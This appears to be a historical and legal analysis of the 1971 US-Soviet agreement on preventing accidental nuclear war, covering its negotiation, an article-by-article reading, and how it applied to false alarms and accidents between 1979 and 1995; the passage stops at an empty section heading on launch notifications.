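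The panel considered two ways to improve the hotline. A new dedicated satellite would be the best and most secure option, but a channel on an existing system, such as the international Intelsat network or the Soviet Molniya satellites, would still make the link faster and less vulnerable. David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, suggested asking for better security and reliability without choosing a method. Kissinger proposed a joint study in which each side could put forward its own ideas, and everyone agreed. The State Department's John Irwin wanted to keep the study as a sideline of SALT instead of starting a separate negotiation.

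Kissinger was also thinking about appearances, because the Helsinki round was close to ending without progress on weapons. With a joint study, "at least one thing would come out of Helsinki".

The hotline agreement that followed used both the American-backed and Soviet satellite systems instead of choosing between them. The United States would provide a circuit through Intelsat and the Soviet Union another through Molniya, and each country would have more than one terminal. The failure of one satellite system or the loss of one building would no longer cut the connection.

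### Sign now, or wait for the rest of SALT

In the summer of 1970 the Soviet Union wanted a partial agreement that would limit ABMs and include measures against accidental war, leaving offensive missiles for later. Kissinger refused on 9 July. Nixon had decided that limits on defensive and offensive weapons had to be agreed together, because an ABM limit alone would leave American missile silos exposed to a Soviet first strike. Dobrynin again offered to remove any objectionable clauses on accidental war, but Kissinger told him the clauses were not the issue.

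Holding back ABM limits made sense because Moscow wanted them badly enough to accept limits on its own missiles in return. The same reasoning applied much less well to accident measures, which gave neither side a military advantage. Delay also prolonged the period in which an accident could happen with no duty to explain it. The strongest reason for waiting was probably political, since an early signing would have given both governments a success to announce and reduced the pressure to conclude the harder negotiations.

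By the summer of 1971 the dispute over linkage had eased. On 20 May the two governments announced that they would work on an ABM agreement together with some limits on offensive weapons. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1971) that this framework could conceivably lead to a relatively early agreement. Washington could now sign a smaller agreement without seeming to abandon its demand on offensive missiles. Nixon's July announcement that he would visit China also made it much harder to mistake an agreement with Moscow for an alliance against Beijing.

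In the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), dated 4 August, Nixon authorized Smith to tell the Soviet delegation that the United States was ready to conclude the agreement without waiting for the rest of SALT. Once Washington approved the working group's text, Smith could initial it, which would settle the wording without yet binding either country. The accord would be an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without a two-thirds Senate vote.

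The signature had to wait for consultations with the allies and Congress. Nixon reserved the final decision on timing and publicity, which he said he would make in light of their reactions and Soviet views. Smith was to tell the Soviets about this condition, so they knew that the allies would see the text before it took effect. This fit a rule of thumb that Philip Farley, Smith's deputy at the arms control agency, had suggested in December for another SALT proposal, that Washington should be willing to show NATO anything it was willing to give the Russians. The preamble also contains an assurance that the agreement is "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country".

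The consultations and final arrangements took eight weeks. On 30 September Secretary of State William Rogers and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, signed the accidents and hotline agreements in Washington.

### Was it easy because it limited no weapons?

Both agreements soon looked minor beside the ABM treaty and the interim agreement on offensive missiles that followed in May 1972. In *SALT and the Strategic Balance*, Barnaby (1972) counted the May 1972 accords as the first substantive results of SALT, after 127 sessions. The accidents agreement probably came first because it required so little of either side.

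Kissinger expected no serious trouble over notification as early as July 1970. At the Verification Panel meeting in December, discussion of the hotline took up about one of the eleven pages of minutes and ended in unanimous agreement. The panel spent far longer on American aircraft based near the Soviet Union, but only rejected its delegation's proposal and asked for more drafts.

The agreement limited no weapons, partly because the negotiators had dropped the proposals that would have made it difficult to reach. Semenov's list included restrictions on submarine patrols, and the Soviet note asked for something close to an alliance. If Moscow had insisted on either, there would probably have been no agreement in 1971.

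Although the agreement set no limits on weapons, nearly thirteen months passed between Dobrynin's offer to drop the third-power clause and Nixon's decision to go ahead. Drafting and technical work on the hotline account for some of that time, but the dispute over ABMs and offensive missiles also delayed the agreement. Its political value was larger than its modest terms suggest. In October 1971, as the White House prepared to announce that Nixon would visit Moscow, Kissinger told colleagues to cite the progress on accidental war, along with SALT and Berlin, as proof that the time was right for a summit.

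## What the agreement requires, article by article

The agreement has fewer than 700 words. Articles 1 to 5 contain the main duties, and Articles 6 to 9 cover communication, consultation, duration and entry into force. The table lists the duties in the U.S. Department of State's published text.

| Article | What triggers the duty | Who must act | How fast | What that government judges for itself |
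|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the duty is continuous | Each government | No deadline | Which safeguards are necessary |
| 2, first sentence | An accidental, unauthorised or other unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation | Both governments | Immediately | Whether the incident could create a risk of nuclear war |
| 2, second sentence | The same kind of incident | The government whose weapon is involved | Immediately | Which measures will make the weapon safe |
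| 3 | Unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems or their communications | The government whose systems are affected | Immediately | Whether the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries |
| 4 | A planned missile launch beyond national territory in the other's direction | The launching government | In advance, with no minimum period | Which launches go in the other's direction |
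| 5 | Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Each government | No deadline | How to avoid being misread, and whether to send or request information |

### Safeguards "as it deems necessary"

In Article 1, each government promises to "maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary" its existing arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government that thinks its arrangements are good enough does not have to improve them. The article sets no minimum standard and mentions neither coded locks nor the two-person rule.

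The US Navy's practice shows how little Article 1 required. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, noted that thousands of nuclear weapons on American naval vessels still had no permissive action links (coded locks). The Navy relied entirely on human procedures to prevent an unauthorised launch. The article allowed this as long as Washington judged the locks unnecessary. Moscow could have complained, but it could hardly have called this a violation.

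A stricter article would have been difficult to agree on. Each government would have wanted to check that the other's safeguards met the standard, which would have required both to reveal how their safeguards worked.

### Accidents that "could create a risk"

Article 2 requires notice of an incident only if it involves a possible nuclear detonation and "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war". A possible detonation seems to include both an explosion that may have been nuclear and a weapon that may still explode.

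The Goldsboro crash of 1961 would probably have met the first test, since one of the bombs came close to exploding. The second test is harder to apply, because once officials knew that the bombs were their own and had not exploded, they could have argued that any risk of war was over and there was nothing to report.

The risk test sensibly spares both governments urgent messages about minor warhead accidents. The word "could" also sets a low threshold, since war need not be likely. However, the government applying the test is often the one that had the accident, and embarrassment gives it a reason not to report.

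The article does not define "immediately" in minutes or hours. It also leaves open whether the time runs from the accident itself, from when a local commander learns of it, or from when the news reaches the capital. But because the duty covers "unexplained" incidents, a government cannot properly wait until it has found the cause before giving notice.

Article 3 requires equally fast notification when warning systems detect objects, but only if the objects are "unidentified". If operators confidently mistake a flock of birds or a satellite for an incoming missile, the object is arguably no longer unidentified, so the duty to notify may not apply in the most dangerous case.

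A notice under Article 3 also reveals something to the other side about what the notifying country's radars and satellites can detect. A report of interference could reveal even more if the other side had caused the interference and wanted to know whether it had worked.

Article 3 is also limited to the risk of nuclear war "between the two countries", while Article 2 has no such limit. Read literally, Article 2 would have required Moscow to tell Washington about an accident that might start a nuclear war with China. The difference may just be loose drafting.

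### Launches "in the direction of the other Party"

Article 4 leaves less room for judgement than the other notification duties because it has no risk test. A government must announce a planned launch that meets the description even if it considers the launch harmless. The article covers all missiles, with or without nuclear warheads.

The article does not explain how closely a missile must head towards the other country to count as going "in the direction of the other Party". A missile fired across an ocean might point roughly towards the other country for part of its flight but land thousands of miles from it. Launches that stay within national territory need no notice, whatever their direction. The article also does not specify how far in advance the notice must come, or whether it must give the time, launch site or target area. The two governments filled most of these gaps for long-range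 missiles in a separate agreement in 1988.

### An explosion at sea

Article 5 covers "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents". Each government makes a binding commitment: it "undertakes to act" in a way that makes the other less likely to misinterpret its actions. Each also "may inform" the other or request information when "in its view" this would help avert nuclear war. This optional provision adds little in law, because governments can already ask each other questions without a treaty. It may still help in practice, because a question sent under an agreed article looks less like an accusation.

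Article 6 requires the two governments to make "primary use" of the hotline for urgent messages. They can send other messages through any channel they choose, including their embassies.

To see how these articles fit together, suppose American underwater microphones pick up a huge explosion in the North Atlantic, where both navies have ships. An American ship carrying nuclear weapons then stops answering its radio. Nobody in Washington knows whether a warhead has gone off, or why.

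Article 2 applies on any reasonable reading, because the incident is unexplained, may have involved a nuclear detonation, and could lead to war. American commanders might think that the Soviet navy had sunk the ship, and Soviet commanders might expect retaliation. Washington must notify Moscow immediately over the hotline. The article prescribes no wording, but a useful message would give the place and time, and explain that the explosion may have involved an American weapon and that nobody had ordered an attack. If any intact weapons are on the seabed, the United States must also try to make them safe.

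Soviet microphones have probably picked up the explosion too. Even if all its ships are safe, Moscow may also have to notify Washington, because Article 2 requires the governments to "notify each other". Only the duty to make the weapon safe falls specifically on the government that owns it. This reading fits the words better than a narrower one in which only the government responsible for the incident must notify the other. A Soviet message that no Soviet ship had fired anything would be among the most useful things Washington could receive.

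Suppose instead that the explosion happens in a remote part of the Southern Ocean and neither country is missing a ship. Perhaps a third country has tested a bomb. The risk of a US–Soviet war seems small, so Article 5 applies. Each government should avoid doing anything the other might misread, such as suddenly sending its missile submarines to sea without explanation. Washington may ask Moscow what it knows, but Moscow has no duty to answer.

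Which of the two articles applies depends largely on how much risk a government sees, so one government could treat an explosion as an Article 2 emergency while the other treats it as a matter for optional exchange.

### Destroying a missile in flight

The second sentence of Article 2 requires the owner of the weapon to "immediately make every effort" to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage". For a bomb lost in a crash, as at Palomares, this means recovering it and making it safe. The requirement is much harder to apply to a missile launched without orders.

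Test missiles carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if a missile goes off course. But Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out that the United States had deployed no such system on its nuclear-armed missiles in the two decades after the agreement. He searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors, and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of the idea. He also complained that the US arms control agency's summary of the agreement omitted this duty. The three-point summary that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces omits it too.

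Frankel thought the intent of Article 2 was clear. He quoted Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, who wrote in 1980 that the agreement created an international obligation to make "every feasible effort" to prevent accidents from causing nuclear war. But "feasible" can support the opposite conclusion, since a government without a destruct device has no feasible way to destroy the missile. Frankel's reading also fits poorly with Article 1, which lets each government decide which technical safeguards it needs. It would be odd for Article 2 to require both governments to install an expensive new safeguard without mentioning it.

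The weaker reading seems more plausible. It requires a government to use whatever means it has when the accident happens, but not to build those means beforehand. For a missile in flight, the duty would then require very little. The government could warn the target country and describe the missile's path, and the target country might try to evacuate people.

Frankel wanted to give the duty some substance. He proposed a "destructive action link", named after the permissive action link, which would work as follows:

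1. Sensors near the silo, radar or infrared satellites detect the launch and alert a control centre.
2. The people with authority to order a launch decide whether this one was unauthorised.
3. The centre sends a secret code by satellite to a receiver on the re-entry vehicle, the part of the missile that carries the warhead.
4. The code triggers an explosion that destroys the warhead in space.
5. The government gives the target country the missile's position and path, so that the target country can watch the destruction and confirm it.

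The radio equipment would be ordinary. Frankel calculated that a transmitter on a high-orbit satellite would need at most 12 watts. It would be simplest to destroy the missile soon after launch, while its engines were still burning, but leaders would probably need more time to decide.

Convincing the target country is harder. The cheapest method would be to disarm the warhead by radio, but the target country would still see the warhead coming and might retaliate. A conventional explosion would be visible on radar, but a dishonest government could stage one that left the warhead intact. Frankel therefore also considered detonating the warhead itself at very low yield in space, because satellites could detect the X-rays as proof that it was gone. That would seem to violate the 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in space, although the target country would be unlikely to object.

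The military's main objection was that an enemy might use the device to destroy American missiles during a war. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes General Thomas Power of the Strategic Air Command, who feared that enemy agents could use such a device to turn the missiles into duds. It also cites the writer Eric Schlosser's account that the command refused to put destruct devices on operational missiles for this reason.

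Frankel had a good answer to part of this. The code would be a random number with about four billion possible values, and the receiver would accept only a few attempts. Even with 100 attempts, an enemy would have much less than a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. A spy who stole the codes would be a more serious threat. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk. Frankel suggested dividing the codes among several sites and adding another code that would permanently switch off the destruct receiver once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack.

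These measures would greatly reduce the danger of sabotage, but the device could also change how leaders behave. Frankel estimated that it would give leaders about 20 more minutes, while their missiles were in flight, to find out whether a warning was real. This would make launch on warning more credible, and he acknowledged that a president might "play chicken" by launching missiles with the intention of destroying them later. He thought the previous 40 years made this unlikely, which is not very reassuring because no leader in those years had the option. The other side would also see real missiles approaching and might fire its own before the first country changed its mind.

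Frankel recommended that both governments study the idea and suggested they could share the cost of the relay satellites. As far as the public record shows, American nuclear missiles still have no such device.

### No inspector, penalty or arbiter

Article 7 provides for consultations about how the agreement is working and about possible amendments, but only "as mutually agreed", so neither government can force the other to attend. The agreement has no inspectors or penalties, and it names no court or other body to settle disputes.

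The wording would make most violations hard to prove even if there were a court to hear them. If a government failed to report a strange radar track, it could claim that it never saw a risk of war. To show otherwise, the other side would need records of what officials believed at the time. An unannounced missile launch would be easier to prove, since satellites can detect it, but the two governments could still argue about its direction.

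### Additions in 1976, 1985 and 1987

The two governments later added to the agreement without rewriting it, mainly through the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body set up in 1972 to oversee the SALT agreements. Frankel found no evidence that the commission changed the wording of Article 2.

On 30 September 1976, exactly five years after signing the agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union concluded a protocol on the immediate notifications that Articles 2 and 3 require. An agreed procedure was useful because the 1971 text gives no format for these messages, and officials in a crisis would have little time to draft one or work out what an unfamiliar one meant. A 1977 American paper on the hotline, published by the National Security Archive, includes a copy of the protocol.

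In June 1985 the United States announced that the commission had produced two "common understandings", one on the 1972 ABM treaty and one on the 1971 agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. Arms control specialists generally describe the second as clarifying that the governments should also notify and consult each other about nuclear incidents involving terrorists or unknown groups.

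The 1971 text arguably covered such incidents, since a bomb in the hands of an unknown group would be an "unexplained incident" by almost any standard. But a government might have thought it had to report only on its own weapons, and the understanding made that excuse harder to use. It also addressed part of Semenov's 1970 concern about third-party attacks, without promising joint retaliation. The duty to render a weapon harmless would still not apply to a bomb that a group had built itself, because neither government would own it.

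In 1987 the two countries agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange routine notices. Under a protocol to that agreement, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, they send the launch notices required by Article 4 through the centres, with content and format to be agreed between them. The hotline remained the main channel for urgent messages about accidents and warnings because the centres were not meant to manage crises.

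### Whether the agreement is still in force

Article 8 gives the agreement no end date, and no article says how to withdraw. By contrast, either country can leave the 1987 agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres with 12 months' written notice. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country may leave a treaty that has no exit clause, normally with 12 months' notice, if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Lawyers could argue about whether the 1971 agreement meets either condition.

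The two governments expressly reaffirmed their obligations under the 1971 agreement in the 1987 agreement, and Russia took over the Soviet Union's role after 1991. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the 1971 agreement as still in force in January 2020. Relations have become much worse since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) reported that staff at the American centre were still exchanging messages with Russia around the clock. Neither government appears to have renounced the 1971 agreement, so it is probably still legally binding.

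## False alarms and accidents under the agreement, 1979 to 1995

Between 1979 and 1995, warning systems in both countries falsely reported missile attacks, and a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank off the American coast. The negotiators seem to have had events like these in mind when they wrote Articles 2 and 3, but there is little sign that either government reported them under those articles.

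American warnings went through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US–Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD combined data from satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's engines, and radars, which track the missile itself. It sent its analysis to command posts at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, at the Pentagon, and at a reserve site in Maryland. The satellites and some radars also sent data directly to those posts, so officers there could check part of NORAD's analysis.

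When something looked odd, officers at the four posts held a telephone conference. *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) counts 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. A more serious alarm led to a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior officials such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hart and Goldwater list four of these for 1979 and 1980. The highest level, a missile attack conference, would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

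### A test program on the live screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a huge Soviet attack. Unlike the false warnings operators had seen before, it looked like an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015). Technicians had been testing a NORAD computer with software that simulated such a strike. The simulated data somehow reached the live display, and the system automatically passed it to the other command posts.

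Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) rejects that account and notes that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money.

In a report attached to Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Harold Brown, by then Secretary of Defense, told President Carter how the military had responded. Within a minute, officers in Nebraska and at the Pentagon noticed that the warning did not make sense. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and tracked none of them, and the satellites had detected no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. Ten fighters took off, as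 did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces.

Other accounts are less reassuring than Brown's. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching, which is hard to reconcile with the six minutes in Brown's report. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, which Brown's report contradicts.

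According to a famous story, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, nearly recommended a nuclear response. His military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed the calls in November 1979, while Kimball dates them to another false alarm on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since that alarm began at about 2:25 a.m. Washington time and Odom later wrote that he had monitored the conference call overnight.

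Article 3, on unexplained warnings, may not have required Washington to report the November alarm. No sensor had detected an object, though officers might reasonably have suspected interference for the first minute or so. But once they knew the missiles were simulated, they could argue that no risk of war remained.

A smaller alarm five weeks earlier fits Article 3 better. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) records that on 3 October one of three West Coast radars indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected a real object, a used rocket body about to fall out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. A hotline message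 could easily have taken that long.

### Brezhnev's complaint

Soviet leaders probably learned of the November alarm from American newspapers. On 13 November Ambassador Dobrynin brought Secretary of State Cyrus Vance an oral message from Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. Vance (1979) passed it to President Carter as the sixth item in an evening report that began with the hostage crisis in Iran.

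Brezhnev accepted that the alarm was a mistake but called it "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by reports that nobody had told Carter or Brown while it was happening. He wrote that such errors must be excluded "not 99, but all 100 per cent". He did not mention the 1971 agreement or complain that Washington had failed to notify him.

The Pentagon drafted a reply that called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshall Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the draft needlessly insulting. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, he pointed out that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and suggested that Americans would also worry about a similar alert in the Soviet Union. He proposed a short reply that would call Brezhnev's concern understandable, explain that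 the press accounts were incomplete, and agree that there should be no errors in such matters.

The officials who wanted a tougher reply suspected a political motive. NATO was due to decide on 12 December whether to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* warned that the Soviet Union might use the alarm to make allies doubt American control of nuclear weapons. TASS, the Soviet news agency, had already commented publicly on the alarm, according to the Office of the Historian. The State Department therefore briefed the allies in late November, before it had answered Brezhnev.

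Vance approved the harsher version by accident and did not want to reopen the matter. An American official delivered that version to a Soviet diplomat on 4 December, 25 days after the alarm. Two weeks later the Soviet embassy replied that Moscow had acted from "profound and natural concern" and had not wanted a polemic.

Shulman was right about the reply. Whatever Moscow's motives, Brezhnev's question about who knew of the alarm was fair. Senator Gary Hart asked NORAD much the same question that December, and the officers answered that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

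### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the summer of 1980 a faulty chip in the communications equipment began to replace some of the zeros with twos.

The first sign came on 28 May, when false missile counts appeared for a few seconds at two command posts, and nobody called a conference. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) combines several accounts, including NORAD's own chronology in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, to reconstruct the longer alarm of 3 June. The accounts disagree on some details, but the sequence was roughly as follows, in Washington time:

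- **2:25 a.m.** A screen at the Strategic Air Command shows two submarine missiles, then 200 missiles 18 seconds later.
- **2:27.** The duty officer there sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines.
- **2:28.** NORAD reports that no sensor has detected a launch. The screen clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard.
- **2:31.** The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles.
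- **2:37.** A Pentagon screen shows 200 submarine missiles.
- **2:39.** The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference. NORAD judges the data false a minute later.
- **2:49.** The same officer calls a threat assessment conference.
- **2:51.** The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- **2:54.** NORAD formally confirms that there is no attack.
- **2:57.** The conference ends. The Strategic Air Command ends its alert a minute later.

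Hart and Goldwater reported that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack and differed from post to post.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. The Strategic Air Command again told its crews to start their engines, although everyone now knew the system could produce false numbers. The Pentagon's conference lasted about two minutes, but the bomber alert ended 17 minutes after the first false display.

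Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip, but stray twos from the chip cannot account for the 9,000 missiles on one screen on 28 May or the six on another on 6 June. Brown also told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again. NORAD removed missile counts from its test messages and added a screen showing what it was sending to the other posts. The Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warnings with direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

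Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to starting a nuclear war. They considered starting bomber engines a sensible precaution and said that sending the bombers to attack would have required many further decisions by senior leaders. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* is more critical, because the procedures kept escalating after officers had good reason to stop. The senators said the threat assessment conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no danger, but it triggered the launch of an aircraft more than ten minutes after NORAD had judged the data false.

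The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, adds that the outcome might have been worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same moment or if relations had been in crisis. A missile test at that moment was a realistic possibility. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union had fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the area one of them might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, which was enough to set off a threat assessment conference.

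The sensors had found no unidentified object in June, as in November, so Article 3 probably did not apply. But Washington had a practical reason to tell Moscow. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet warning officers might see American forces going on alert and put their own forces on alert, creating a chain reaction. An official would not rule it out, and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. A short message explaining why the bomber crews had started their engines might have reduced that danger.

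Washington does not appear to have sent a notification. Foreign Minister Gromyko later raised the false alarms with the American ambassador, and Dobrynin asked the new Secretary of State, Edmund Muskie, about them on 16 June. Muskie told him that human judgement would prevent a false signal from creating a danger of war.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, September 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm occurred on the night of 26 September 1983 and came from satellites that had entered service nine months earlier. A computer at the satellite command centre south of Moscow reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, enough for a "missile attack" warning. The alarm went automatically to the headquarters of the early-warning forces and apparently on to the General Staff, the central military command (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms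 and nuclear weapons incidents*).

The officer on duty was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellites' visual images did not confirm the launches. He reported that the alarm was false. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, did not believe the United States would start a war with only a few missiles, and knew that the new system was not yet reliable. A commission later found that the software had misread the satellite signal in difficult lighting.

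Podvig thinks the many accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war somewhat exaggerate the danger, because several steps stood between the alarm and a launch. The General Staff would first have had to accept the warning and arrange a call with the country's leaders. Those leaders could then have issued a "preliminary command", which made it physically possible to send a launch order to the missile forces. After that, the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before asking for the launch order. Podvig finds no evidence that the General Staff was considering even the first of these steps.

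Podvig's argument about how the system was meant to work is persuasive, but it is harder to know how Soviet leaders would have behaved in such a tense autumn if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Podvig acknowledges that the system made launch on warning technically possible, and that most of what is known about Soviet incidents comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Still, other alarms had reached the General Staff without starting the launch procedure. In January 1978 a radar commander in the Far East ran a training program to impress a visiting party official, and it sent a false warning of a Chinese attack up the chain of command. Headquarters cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

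Article 3 did not clearly apply to either case. The 1978 alarm suggested a war with China, not the United States. In 1983 the computer identified the signals as missiles and Petrov decided they were an error, so there was arguably never an "unidentified" object. Reporting the 1983 alarm would also have revealed to Washington that the new satellites were unreliable. No published evidence shows that Moscow reported it. One of the main Soviet accounts of the alarm appeared only in 1993, in a Russian military journal.

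### The loss of K-219, October 1986

In October 1986, there was an explosion in a missile tube on the Soviet submarine K-219. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev sent President Reagan a message about the fire aboard two hours before TASS reported it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. Moscow assured the White House that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion, an accidental missile launch or radioactive contamination. Reagan offered help, and a spokesman praised Moscow for its quick notice.

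The submarine sank on 6 October, about 800 kilometres east of the American coast. Kudrik (1997) reported that the cause of the explosion was still unclear, and that theories included a defect in the missile tube and a fire. The Politburo met on the day of the sinking, and Kudrik (2003) describes the meeting from a shorthand record. Gorbachev asked whether sabotage could be responsible, and the navy chief, Vladimir Chernavin, said there was no evidence for that, according to the National Security Archive. Moscow had therefore told Washington about the fire without knowing its cause, and while Gorbachev could still suspect foreign involvement.

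An explosion aboard a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, within range of the United States, was close to what Article 2 describes. Moscow's assurances covered roughly what Washington would have wanted from a notice under the article. It is unclear whether Moscow regarded its message as a formal notice.

Gorbachev had other reasons to be open. He was about to meet Reagan in Reykjavik to discuss nuclear weapons, and foreign governments had criticised Moscow that spring for being slow to announce the Chernobyl disaster. He also had little chance of hiding a burning submarine in waters that the US Navy watched closely.

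### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

The last of these alarms began with a real rocket. Early on 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. The rocket was much larger than any previously launched from the site.

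Norway had announced the planned launch and the areas of sea where parts of the rocket might fall. Podvig thinks the most likely explanation for the alarm is that this notice never reached the radar's operators, and may not have reached the early-warning command centre either. The failure seems to have been on the Russian side. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

Norway was not a party to the 1971 agreement, so Article 4 did not require it to announce the launch. The later launch-notice rules between Washington and Moscow did not cover Norwegian rockets either. Russian radar had detected an object that operators apparently could not identify, and one serious possibility was an American missile. If Russian officers thought the detection could lead to war, Article 3 required Moscow to tell Washington immediately. There is no public evidence that it did.

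Accounts differ on how far the alarm went. The day after the launch, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the portable terminal linking him to the military command, to talk to military leaders during the incident. Podvig doubts this. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the following day. Even if Yeltsin was telling the truth, he and his commanders could at most have issued the preliminary command at that stage, and no account claims that they did.

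According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), some Western analysts worried that the incident exposed a failure of Russian command and control, while Russian experts replied that their system had worked. Both views have some support, because Russia's satellites could reliably show that the United States had not fired its land-based missiles but could not rule out an attack by Trident missiles from submarines in the Atlantic or Pacific. An American statement that no submarine had fired anything would have helped if Russian leaders had believed it.

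### Why there is so little record of notices

The public record contains no confirmed formal notice under Article 2 or Article 3 for any of these events. Gorbachev's message about K-219 comes closest.

That is weak evidence that the two governments never used the articles, because they had good reasons to keep such messages secret. The 1976 protocol on immediate notifications, which set out the procedure for sending them, took effect in March 1977 but, according to the National Security Archive, may have remained entirely secret until the Carter library released it in 2013. Soviet records are especially thin. Even NORAD kept no record of false data from its own computers before June 1980, though its spokesmen estimated that the computers produced such data two or three times a year.

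The lack of known notices is equally weak evidence that the agreement failed. Officials may have resolved most alarms before they thought there was any risk of war, and so had nothing to report. But it seems fairly clear that Washington did not tell Moscow about the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 at the time. Brezhnev based his complaint on news reports, and his diplomats were still asking about the June alarms days later.

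In nearly every case, officers settled the alarm by checking one source against another. In the United States they compared NORAD's display with data from the satellites and radars, and Petrov compared a computer's warning with a visual picture. This was faster than asking the other government and did not require trusting its answer. A notice would have been more useful for explaining precautions the other side might see, such as bomber crews starting their engines, or for filling gaps in what a country's own sensors could detect, as in Russia in 1995.

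The time available for such checks depends partly on how soon a government is prepared to launch. Podvig considers the Soviet decision to wait for nuclear explosions before launching perhaps the most important protection against false alarms. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. Podvig suspects the actual procedures have changed little.

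## Advance notice of missile launches, 1971 to the present

There is much more evidence of governments announcing missile launches in advance than of governments reporting accidents or unexplained warnings. The duty to announce launches was narrow at first, because Article 4 left out launches within national territory and the Soviet Union was wide enough to test a long-range missile entirely inside its borders. Washington and Moscow later extended the duty to all their long-range missiles. Moscow also agreed to a version of it with Beijing, but China has never made such an agreement with the United States.

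### From Article 4 to the 1988 agreement

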